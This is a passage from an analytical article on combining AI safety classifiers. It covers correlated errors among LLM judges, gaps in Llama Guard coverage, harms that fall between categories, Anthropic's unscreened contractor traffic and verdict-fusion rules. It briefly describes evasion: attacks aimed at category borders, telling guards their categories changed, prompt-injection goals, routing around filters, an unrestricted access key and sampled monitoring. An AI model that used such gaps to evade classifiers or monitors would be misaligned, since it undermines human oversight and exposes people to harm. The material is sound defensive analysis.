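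Their conclusion was also narrower than some readers thought, because redundancy did help. Groups of three programs, voting by majority, failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, about 17 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times, so an estimate that assumed independence would have greatly understated the risk.

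Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five agent systems and 23 models, and asked for each program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those programs never failed in the million-input run. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. The main cause was a geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle containing them.

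Ron and colleagues could calculate phi, the correlation between two programs' failures, for 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems. In 87 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 50 the correlation was zero or negative. An average over all pairs would describe hardly any of them, so a developer choosing a second classifier needs the correlation between that classifier and the first.

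Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419, so voting removed that program's unusual mistakes much more effectively than the common ones.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Some classifiers are themselves LLMs, so it matters how often different LLMs get the same items wrong. Researchers often summarise such overlap as an effective number, meaning how many independent classifiers would carry the same information as the correlated ones in use. For *k* classifiers with an average correlation of φ between pairs:

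effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Two classifiers with a correlation (φ) of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.43 independent classifiers. As the number of classifiers grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/φ, so at this correlation it cannot exceed 2.5.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine LLMs from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes.

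The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On three further datasets, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

| Dataset | Panel | Best judge | Estimate for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
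| SNLI (inference) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Smarter ways of weighting the votes hardly helped. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent estimate. A method that used the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

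These tasks test language inference and preference between answers, not safety, so a correlation of 0.39 is at best a rough starting guess for two LLM classifiers that look for dangerous requests. The labels are also debatable, because people disagreed about many of the items, but ambiguity can't explain the whole result. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

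These results are also about majority votes, whereas the any-flag rule needs only one correct verdict to catch a harmful item. An average judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but all nine were wrong on only 51, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. At least one judge was therefore right on 95% of items, although the majority was right on only 72%. For a pair of judges with average error rates and correlation, the second would be right on about 41% of the items the first got wrong, which is still useful but far below the 68% expected if they were independent.

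*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but in a legal quiz that only helps if you know which model to believe. A developer stacking risk classifiers under the any-flag rule doesn't need to know, because one correct flag is enough. However, the stack then also raises every classifier's false alarms.

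For the same reason, a developer can't use the effective number to calculate the joint miss rate. It measures how much information an average of the verdicts carries, so it suits votes and summed scores. Ten of the classifiers from the example with plain and disguised requests have an effective number of 1.48. Raising their individual miss rate of 10% to that power gives a joint miss rate of 3.3%, but together they actually miss 1.4% of harmful requests. For two classifiers, the same calculation gives 6.0%, which is below the true rate of 6.8%.

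#### Does it help to buy the second model from another company?

A second classifier catches only a little of what the first one missed, according to Kohli's data. The average correlation was 0.389 between judges from different families and about 0.436 between judges from the same family. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the most similar of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603).

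Using a different model seems to be much better than using the same one twice. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt, then had groups of solutions vote on each test. Groups of three and five achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when every solution came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt. By analogy, a second classifier made by giving the same LLM a different prompt will probably help less than one that uses a different model.

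In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. When both were wrong, models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

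The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it should not be read as a correlation between two safety classifiers. A yes/no classifier can be wrong about a harmful request in only one way, so two classifiers that both miss it always agree, and the useful measure is how often both miss it. The result is still relevant to classifiers because it suggests that LLMs share the causes of their errors, and that better models may share more of them. That could happen if progress removes the easy errors and leaves the hard ones, as in the retraining example. However, a question with an incorrect answer key would also make accurate models look wrong together.

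A hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues measures something closer to the joint miss rate. They simulated firms that each used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.3% chance of getting no interview, but about 20% of applicants in the simulation got none. Some may have been poor candidates whom every firm should reject, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result shows how far off the independent formula can be when 20 models judge the same material.

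#### Three radiology models, one wrong answer

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. They tested 34 LLMs on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions and formed four groups of three. All three members of a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions when working from memory, and 6.5% when they also received reference material from an automatic search. If three models had the average error rate of the 34 and erred independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, even counting cases where they chose different wrong options.

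The highest figure, 9.0%, came from a group of large models from three companies (Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek) when they had the search results. A group of three sizes of the same model, Qwen, had 5.5% under the same conditions. The gap is seven questions out of 200, which doesn't show that mixing companies makes things worse but gives a developer little reason to rely on it. Every model also received the same search results, so a misleading passage could have led all three to the same mistake. Similarly, if two classifiers read the same shortened version of a conversation, neither can react to the text that was removed.

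The failures were concentrated in a few questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. All 34 models got one particular question wrong. On 15 questions, more than half of the models chose an answer that a radiologist had labelled high-risk. On average, the groups were no better at avoiding such answers than their best member.

Giving the models more information helped much more than adding votes. When the researchers provided a short explanation written by a clinician, with one distracting sentence added, all three models in the large-model group chose the same wrong option on 2.0% of questions, down from 7.0% when working from memory. For the Qwen group, the rate fell from 7.5% to 1.5%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so these results are an upper limit on what extra context can do. Still, they suggest that some items are hard because the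 models lack information, and that a second classifier with different information may catch more than one that is only a different model.

### Do three generations of Llama Guard share a weakness?

Meta's Llama Guard safety classifiers each check a prompt against a list of harms, so they are broader than narrow risk classifiers. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) tested three generations of Llama Guard on requests to write articles based on false claims, such as a vaccine causing infertility. The paper used 83,660 prompts in each of eight languages and counted every prompt that a classifier allowed as a miss.

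The last column gives a range for the share of prompts that all three guards missed, because the flag rates don't determine the exact figure. That share can't be higher than the best guard's miss rate, or lower than the share that would go unflagged if no two guards flagged the same prompt.

| Language | Guard 1 flags | Guard 2 flags | Guard 3 flags | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% | 47–57% |
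| Arabic | 5.5% | 5.0% | 46.7% | 43–53% |
| French | 1.5% | 8.3% | 37.8% | 52–62% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% | 58–66% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% | 39–50% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 63–68% |
| Nepali | 0.2% | 4.0% | 42.2% | 54–58% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% | 87–91% |

Running all three guards would still let through at least 87% of the prompts in Igbo, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. Khan and colleagues think a lack of training data is the likely reason for the poor Igbo results. Even in English, the three guards would miss at least 47%. Many of these prompts fit none of the guards' categories, and adding a second guard that lacks the same categories wouldn't help.

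The guards don't appear to share a consistent weakness in languages with little training data. Guards 2 and 3 both flag the most prompts in Urdu and the fewest in Igbo, but they differ on Nepali, which is the second-worst language for Guard 2 and the fourth-best for Guard 3. Guard 1 flags a larger share of prompts in Igbo than in Turkish, Urdu, Farsi or Nepali.

Even a clear pattern by language would be weak evidence about the overlap. If Guards 2 and 3 made independent errors within each language, the differences between languages would produce an error correlation of only about 0.015 over the whole set. The correlation would be this small because Guard 2 misses about 90% or more of the prompts in every language, so its miss rate varies little. The true correlation could be much higher if the two guards tend to miss the same prompts within a language, but flag rates can't show whether they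 do.

Answering this question requires each guard's verdict on each prompt. Guard 3 misses 57.4% of the English prompts, and a developer needs to know how many of those Guard 2 flags. If the two guards' errors were independent, Guard 2 would flag 6.1% of them, but the published flag rates are consistent with any share from 0% to 10.6%.

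## Which harms fall between the categories?

A stack of accurate classifiers can still miss some harms, such as the false claims that fit none of the Llama Guards' categories. This can happen in four ways. An unlisted harm fits no classifier's category. For example, a stack that screens for weapons, hacking and leaked personal data has no category for a forged court document. A border harm belongs partly to two categories and scores just under the threshold in each. A cumulative harm appears only when a reader puts several messages or actions together. Unscreened traffic reaches the model by a route where a classifier isn't running.

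### How much harm does the whole stack catch?

To find a stack's total recall, divide all harm into parts and weight the recall on each part by its size. If *s* is a part's share of all harm and *r* is the stack's recall on that part, then:

total recall = *s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*r*ₙ

Suppose a stack's categories cover 80% of harmful requests, and the stack catches 90% of those. If it also happens to flag 10% of the harmful requests outside those categories, its total recall is 72% + 2%, or 74%.

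| Change to the stack | From covered harm | From uncovered harm | Total recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| Recall on covered harm rises to 95% | 76% | 2% | 78% |
| New classifier catches 70% of half the uncovered harm | 72% | 8% | 80% |
| Recall on covered harm rises to 100% | 80% | 2% | 82% |

Adding the new classifier catches more harmful requests than halving the misses of all the existing ones, even though it is mediocre and covers only a tenth of all harm. At 50% recall, it would still match the gain from raising the existing classifiers' recall to 95%. But if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the new classifier has a 1% false positive rate, it adds as many as 10,000 false alarms per million requests while catching 6 more harmful ones. Retraining the existing classifiers catches 4 more and need not add any false alarms.

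The shares are the hardest numbers in the formula to estimate. A developer who studies flagged requests learns very little about the uncovered part, because the stack rarely flags anything there. If the uncovered share is really 40%, total recall is 58% with the same classifiers. The shares can also change. Some people the stack blocks will turn to something it doesn't cover, and if that makes the split even, total recall falls to 50%.

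It also matters whether the shares measure requests or expected damage. If they measure requests, one request for help with a pandemic virus counts the same as one for a phishing email. If they measure expected damage, the uncovered 20% of requests might account for only 2% of the harm, and improving recall on the biology category would matter far more than adding a category for something minor. This is probably the best argument for deliberately leaving some harms uncovered.

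### Do published lists of hazards agree?

Many developers start from a published list of harm categories. The AILuminate benchmark, from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 hazard categories. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has 14, and Nvidia's Aegis 2.0 dataset has more than 20. These lists overlap a good deal, but they divide up harm differently.

| Harmful content | AILuminate | Llama Guard 3 | Aegis 2.0 |
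|---|---|---|---|
| A false date for an election | Specialised advice | Elections | Political content, misinformation and conspiracy |
| Help growing a virus as a weapon | Indiscriminate weapons | Indiscriminate weapons | No category of its own (closest: guns and illegal weapons) |
| Swearing | None | None | Profanity |

A developer who built one classifier for each Aegis label would have a profanity classifier but no biology classifier. Comparing two products by their category names could also be misleading, since "weapons" might mean firearms in one and pathogens in the other.

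The same category name can cover different harms. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, point out that a privacy violation on social media has little in common with one in a human resources department. To build a benchmark from real rules, they had an AI agent collect more than 150 policy documents in eight domains, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity. They extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. A list of 14 categories can't name all of these risks, so whether a classifier covers a given one depends on how broadly it applies its categories.

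Some misuse looks ordinary enough to escape a list of categories that names its general subject. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), AI poses a greater risk across the whole sequence of steps in a cyberattack than in developing exploits at scale. A cybersecurity category centred on exploits covers only one of those steps and could miss others, such as sorting through stolen files, which can look like office work.

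### What do guards catch outside their own categories?

The 10% accidental catch rate in the example above was a guess. Kang and colleagues' benchmark gives some idea of the real range, because they tested 19 general safety guards on all eight domains, including some that many of the guards weren't built to cover. For each rule, they had a language model with weak safeguards write examples that broke the rule, then produced harmless versions on the same topic. The legal examples include forged documents, fabricated evidence and fraudulent filings.

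Five guards each caught 1.5% or less of the harmful legal examples. If a developer ran all five under the any-flag rule, together they would catch at most 2.0%, the sum of their recalls. Some of the others appeared to do much better. The table also gives each guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The last column gives the F1 score of a guard that flags at random with the same recall, on a test set that is half harmful.

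| Guard | Recall in law | F1 score | F1 from random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 86.6% | 62.2% | 63.4% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 74.3% | 80.2% | 59.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.8% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| WildGuard | 63.8% | 76.4% | 56.1% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 1.5% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI text moderation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Llama Guard 2 has the highest legal recall of the 19 guards, but its F1 score is no better than random flagging, so it must have flagged most of the harmless legal examples too. Llama Guard 4 has the same problem. Granite Guardian and WildGuard do distinguish harmful legal text from harmless text, and Kang and colleagues suggest that Granite Guardian's training may have focused on regulated business content. So outside its own categories, a guard may flag almost nothing, flag almost everything, or work fairly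 well, and recall alone doesn't distinguish the last two.

OpenAI's text moderation has categories for harms such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. A forged affidavit doesn't fit any of these, so zero recall in law doesn't make the moderation tool a bad product. The examples are also synthetic, so real legal misuse could be easier or harder to detect.

A guard model can perform very differently on subjects that sound similar. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 69.8% of harmful examples in cybersecurity but only 7.5% in code generation, where the rules cover insecure programming patterns and biased code. A developer who tested it on hacking requests and assumed the result held for code in general would greatly overestimate its coverage.

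Newer versions don't reliably fill the gaps either. On examples that break rules from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, recall was 9.8% for the first Llama Guard, 60.2% for the second, 24.5% for the third and 3.4% for the fourth. A stack that happened to catch these violations through Llama Guard 2 would have lost nearly all of that protection after two upgrades, with no change to any category the developer was monitoring.

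#### From harmful text to harmful actions

Guards built to judge text face a similar problem when AI agents take actions such as sending emails and moving money. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on two sets of examples. The first was his own collection of 60 agent actions, some of which broke rules on payments, personal data and other matters. The guard flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable actions. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, where the guard flagged 54% of the attackers' goals and 10% of ordinary user requests.

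The samples are small, and with only 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, the guard's true recall on goals like these could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 70%. Still, the false positive rates are almost the same, so a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain the drop. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful content carries over only partly to rules about what an agent may do.

Missing information is probably a second cause. The guard saw each instruction without its history, but an instruction to send a payment is harmless if it comes from the account holder and an attack if it comes from a stranger's web page. In a separate experiment on 123 pairs of cases, Ray kept the action and all the text the same and swapped only which instruction came from the user and which from an untrusted source. Each model's score was how often it ranked the unauthorised case as riskier, with ties counted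 as half, so a model that ignored the source would score 50%. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored exactly 50%, one with 3 billion scored 56%, and one with 7 billion scored 97%. No category of content can capture this type of harm, because the content is the same in both cases. The classifier needs information about who gave the instruction, and must be capable enough to use it.

### Harms on a border

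Suppose someone asks for help tampering with the chemical dosing controls at a waterworks. The cybersecurity classifier scores the request 0.46, because much of it concerns chemistry, and the chemical weapons classifier scores it 0.47, because much of it concerns software. If both thresholds are 0.5, the request passes, because the any-flag rule does not take into account that both scores came close.

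A request on the border between two categories has two chances of being flagged, but each chance may be poor. If each classifier catches 90% of typical requests in its category but only 30% of border requests, and their errors are independent, the pair catches 51% of border requests. That is well below the 90% each classifier achieves alone on typical requests. The written rules can create the same gap if the biology team assumes that a type of request belongs to cybersecurity and the cybersecurity team assumes it belongs to biology.

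The borders between categories also move when a developer updates one classifier. When Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier on Fable 5, it specified in detail which benign uses to allow. If the old, broader classifier had been catching some requests near the border by accident, the narrower one would catch fewer of them. A test that used only clearly biological examples wouldn't show the loss, so it makes sense to retest the neighbouring categories after any such update.

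Attackers can target the boundaries between categories. One way Kang and colleagues disguised harmful examples was to tell the guard that its list of categories had changed. They found that every guard remained vulnerable to attacks refined by trial and error, though the guards did better on the most severe risks.

### Harms that build up over several steps

Suppose an AI agent is shopping for a party under three rules: no alcohol, no more than one cake, and a total under $200. A guard that checks each action on its own can catch the agent adding a bottle of wine to the basket. It can't catch a second cake, because adding a cake is allowed, or a broken budget, because cheap items can still add up to $200. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of 59,997 pairs. Each pair combines a written rule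 with a recording of a web agent's actions, and the guard has to decide whether the agent broke the rule.

Wen and colleagues found that guards trained to detect unsafe content didn't transfer to this task. Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 often labelled recordings as safe when they contained clear violations, partly because hazard lists don't include some of the harms, such as those involving cakes. Because 57.6% of the pairs in this benchmark contain no violation, a guard that always answered "no violation" would catch nothing and still be 57.6% accurate, so accuracy figures need to be compared with that baseline.

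Showing the classifier more of the history helps. Kang and colleagues' guards were more reliable on conversations, in which the user's intent emerged gradually, than on single requests. But waiting for the whole history can mean flagging too late, since an agent can't take back an email or a payment. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested guards on recordings cut off after the first one to five actions, when the full recordings averaged 9.3. Early on, there may be no evidence yet, and a guard that flags anyway will stop many agents that would have done nothing harmful.

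Some cumulative harms don't need a classifier. Ray's example is a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient, which an ordinary program can enforce by keeping a running total and blocking any transfer that would exceed the limit. The program makes no errors as long as every transfer goes through it and its clock is trustworthy. Ray proves that a broad class of rules can be enforced this way, including rate limits and bans on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A rule against emailing personal data to strangers can't be, because something has to judge whether the text is personal data. Most of the harms that stacks are meant to catch, such as help with weapons, also require this kind of judgment, so a program can't catch them by keeping a total.

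### Traffic that no classifier reads

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large case of unscreened traffic, which Constantin (2026) details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In May 2025, the company first deployed models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

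The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a record of what the classifiers would have caught. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many of them couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated people it worries about. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job testing the model with harmful requests.

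Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during those months, which was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, leaving 62 others. Such a small number among 133 million suggests that little misuse took place, but how reassuring it is depends on the recall of the one classifier that produced it.

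In the coverage formula, recall on unscreened traffic is zero. If 5% of harmful requests take an unscreened route, a stack with 90% recall on the rest catches 85.5% of them overall. A redundant classifier doesn't help, because a setting that turns off one check can easily turn off its backup too. The unscreened share can also grow quickly once someone discovers the route and tells others. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that if he heard someone had got past the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that they had literally gone around them.

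He also agrees with what he describes as Anthropic's main worry, that other gaps like this one exist. Two other failures in his account give some reason to think so. A small number of contractors separately obtained a key that gave them unrestricted conversations with Claude Mythos Preview, and a different set of filters, meant to keep certain documents out of training data, was set up wrongly for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A filter that isn't running produces no flags, so it can be mistaken for one that has nothing to find. Comparing the number of requests the model answered with the number each classifier scored would expose such a gap without any judgement about harm.

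Other gaps are deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. After incidents in such environments, the company asked all these testers to commit to a set of best practices. It is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

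Sampling also leaves part of the traffic unchecked. According to thezvi, one of the after-the-fact monitors of Anthropic's internal use of its models checks 25% of certain potentially consequential actions. A monitor with 90% recall that checks a random quarter of the traffic catches 22.5% of single harmful acts. If the chances were independent, it would catch at least one of ten such acts by the same user 92% of the time. Sampling is a reasonable way to find persistent abuse, but it does little against someone who needs only one answer.

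### Would an "other" category or a written policy close the gaps?

Critics of narrow categories point to these gaps. Defenders reply that a developer can add a catch-all classifier for harms the others don't cover, or give a language model a written policy to read each time it checks a request. Both options can catch unlisted harms without a new classifier for each one, but neither helps with unscreened traffic. Aegis 2.0 already has labels for "other" and "needs caution".

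A catch-all classifier can't dismiss anything as off topic. A biology classifier can easily pass a question about tax law, while a catch-all has to assess whether the question might be harmful in some way that nobody listed. If a catch-all catches 40% of the uncovered harm in the earlier example, total recall rises to 80%, the same as with the new narrow classifier. But if 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and the catch-all has a 2% false positive rate, it adds as many as 20,000 false alarms per million requests, or about 3,300 for each extra catch. A narrow classifier with a 0.2% false positive rate would add about 330 per extra catch. These rates are invented, but a catch-all will usually have a higher false positive rate than a narrow classifier.

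Ray tested something close to a catch-all on a working agent. He had a model rate how likely each action was to break any policy on safety, security, privacy, authorisation or financial control, and blocked the actions with high ratings. With a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge, successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But the judge blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. It blocked 85% of actions in one group of 560 runs where no attack succeeded even without it. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of actions, but successful attacks fell only from 45 to 30, a difference that could be due to chance.

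These models are small, and a better judge would need to block less. How well one strong model can apply many policies at once is a separate question. A catch-all may still be more useful if it only flags requests for human review. The developer would learn from clusters of similar flagged requests which narrow classifier to build next, and false alarms would take up reviewers' time instead of blocking users.

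A written policy is more specific, and the developer can change it without retraining. PolicyGuardBench tests this approach by giving the guard each rule along with the agent's actions. General-purpose models with about 70 billion parameters reached over 88% accuracy, while most of those with 3 to 8 billion scored between 61% and 69%. Wen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for the task, and it stayed accurate on types of website that were not in its training data. So even a small model seems able to learn to read and apply a rule.

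The false alarms are still considerable. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large general-purpose model, had 86.1% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.1%. If the test set has the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, these figures imply that the model caught about 86% of violations and wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pairs when checking one rule. If an agent had to satisfy five rules and the errors were independent, the model would wrongly flag about 53% of harmless recordings.

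The real figure for a long policy is probably lower. Wen and colleagues matched many of the rules to recordings they were relevant to, but most rules in a real policy are irrelevant to most requests. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be mistakes in the benchmark, since people who relabelled a sample of the pairs agreed with the original labels only 89.8% of the time. But a written policy, like a set of narrow classifiers, omits any harm that nobody thought to include.

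## Which rule should combine the verdicts?

Even with good coverage, a developer has to combine several verdicts into one decision. The any-flag rule is the usual choice, but other rules produce very different errors from the same verdicts. Engineers have studied this problem for decades in sensor networks, where a central computer uses reports from many sensors to decide whether something is there. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik et al., 2026) surveys the main rules, most of which apply just as well to classifiers.

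### Counting the flags

The simplest rules block a request if at least *k* of *n* classifiers flag it. With *k* = 1 this is the any-flag rule, with *k* = *n* it is the all-flags rule (logical AND), and with *k* just over half of *n* it is a majority vote. Applying these rules requires only the verdicts.

Raising *k* lowers both recall and the false positive rate, but the loss of recall depends on whether the classifiers target the same risk. The table assumes five classifiers with independent errors, each with 90% recall on its own risk and a 2% false positive rate. In the partitioned stack, only one classifier targets hacking, and the other four flag hacking requests at the same 2% rate as harmless ones.

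| Flags needed | Hacking recall, redundant | Hacking recall, partitioned | False positive rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any flag) | 99.999% | 90.8% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 7.0% | 0.38% |
| 3 (majority) | 99.1% | 0.2% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.003% | under 0.0001% |
| 5 (all flags) | 59.0% | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |

In a partitioned stack, a harmful request should trigger only one classifier, so a majority vote would discard more than 99% of the true alarms, and requiring two flags would discard 92%. When a second classifier also flags a hacking request, its flag is usually a false alarm that happens to fall on a harmful request.

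The two-flag rule looks good for the redundant stack only because the errors are independent. In the earlier example with plain and disguised requests, three classifiers have 94.5% recall under the any-flag rule and 90.7% under a majority vote, compared with 90.0% for one alone. The vote catches nearly all the plain requests but only 8.6% of the disguised ones, while a single classifier catches 18%. Voting reinforces the verdict most of the classifiers would reach anyway, so an attacker who finds a disguise that fools most of them is more likely to get past the vote than past one classifier. However, the vote lowers the false positive rate from 2% to 0.12% if the false alarms are independent.

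That exchange can make sense when the main problem is refusing too much. OutGuard, the system in *Safe responses matter* (2026), attaches small classifiers to several layers of a model. Each classifier labels the model's answer harmful or safe, and the system releases the answer if more than half label it safe. Because all the classifiers read the same model's activations, their errors may well overlap.

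### Highest score and average score

A yes/no verdict discards how close the score was to the threshold. The highest-score rule takes the largest score in the stack and blocks the request if that score exceeds a threshold, so it keeps this information for one classifier. If every classifier has the same threshold, this rule blocks the same requests as the any-flag rule and therefore has the same recall and false positive rate. It also gives the developer a single number for ranking requests or adjusting the threshold.

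The scores have to be comparable, however. A score of 0.7 from the biology classifier might mean a 70% chance of harm, while the same score from the hacking classifier means 5%. A common threshold would then produce far too many hacking flags. Developers fix this by calibrating each classifier so that its scores match how often requests with those scores turn out to be harmful. Calibration requires labelled examples for every classifier, with a realistic proportion of harmful requests.

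A weighted average suits a redundant stack, where it can cancel out one classifier's unusual mistakes. With good weights it can both raise recall and lower false positives, but choosing those weights takes labelled data. In a partitioned stack, low scores from the other classifiers pull down a true alarm. With equal weights, a weapons request that scores 0.95 on one classifier and 0.02 on the other four averages 0.21, below a vaguely suspicious request that scores 0.25 on all five.

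Calculating the chance that at least one harm applies avoids this dilution. If the waterworks request's scores of 0.46 and 0.47 were calibrated, independent probabilities, that chance would be 71%, so this rule would block the request. But 24 independent categories with a 3% chance each would give 52%, so the rule would also block a request that every classifier scored as low risk.

### Likelihood-ratio fusion

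These rules don't necessarily give a reliable classifier more influence than an unreliable one. The best way to do that is to consider every possible pattern of verdicts, such as "A flags and B doesn't". Two classifiers produce four patterns, and five produce 32. Any rule for combining yes/no verdicts amounts to a list of patterns to block.

Blocking a pattern adds its share of harmful requests to the stack's recall and its share of harmless requests to the false positive rate. A developer with a fixed allowance of false alarms should therefore start with the patterns that offer the most recall for each false alarm. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

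likelihood ratio = share of harmful requests with the pattern / share of harmless requests with the pattern

The best rule blocks the pattern with the highest ratio, then the next highest, until the allowance runs out. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma applied to verdicts. (If the last pattern doesn't quite fit, the exact optimum blocks a random part of it.)

The ratios are easier to estimate if the classifiers' errors are independent, separately among harmful and harmless requests. Each pattern's ratio is then a product. A classifier with recall *r* and false positive rate *f* contributes *r*/*f* if it flags the request and (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*) if it doesn't. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

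score = sum of log(*r*/*f*) over classifiers that flag + sum of log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*)) over those that don't

Chair and Varshney published this rule in 1986. According to *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015), it is optimal when the detectors are fixed and their observations are independent given the truth. That paper uses the rule to check a phone user's identity from writing style, app use, web browsing and location. Independence is more plausible there than for several classifiers run on the same text.

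#### When a flag suggests that a request is harmless

Suppose classifiers A and B both look for hacking. A has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, while B has 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate. The last column assumes that 0.1% of requests are harmful.

| Verdicts | Share of harmful | Share of harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 54% | 0.1% | 540 | 35% |
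| Only A flags | 36% | 0.9% | 40 | 3.8% |
| Only B flags | 6% | 9.9% | 0.61 | 0.06% |
| Neither flags | 4% | 89.1% | 0.045 | 0.004% |

A flag from B multiplies the odds of harm by 6, but the absence of a flag from A divides them by about 10. A request that only B flags is therefore slightly less likely to be harmful than an unchecked one.

As more false alarms become acceptable, the best rule changes from requiring both flags (54% recall, 0.1% false positives) to following A alone (90% and 1%), and then to the any-flag rule (96% and 10.9%). Following B alone is never the best choice.

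A ratio below 1 doesn't settle whether to block. If the aim is to minimise expected cost, the developer should block a pattern when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At this base rate, blocking requests that only B flags makes sense if one miss is worse than about 1,650 false alarms. That judgment could be reasonable for help with a pandemic virus but absurd for help with spam. A developer could also use a different rule for each response, sending a request to a weaker model if either classifier flags it but having someone review the account only if both do.

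#### What the formula needs, and where it breaks

The full rule requires each detector's error rates, the base rate and the costs, as *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) points out. A developer can replace the base rate and costs with a limit on false alarms, but still needs the error rates. Without them, engineers often use simpler rules. *Energy-efficient Decision Fusion for Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) describes counting flags as one such rule, and *Quantized Fusion Rules for Energy-Based Distributed Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2015) includes a version that weights every sensor equally.

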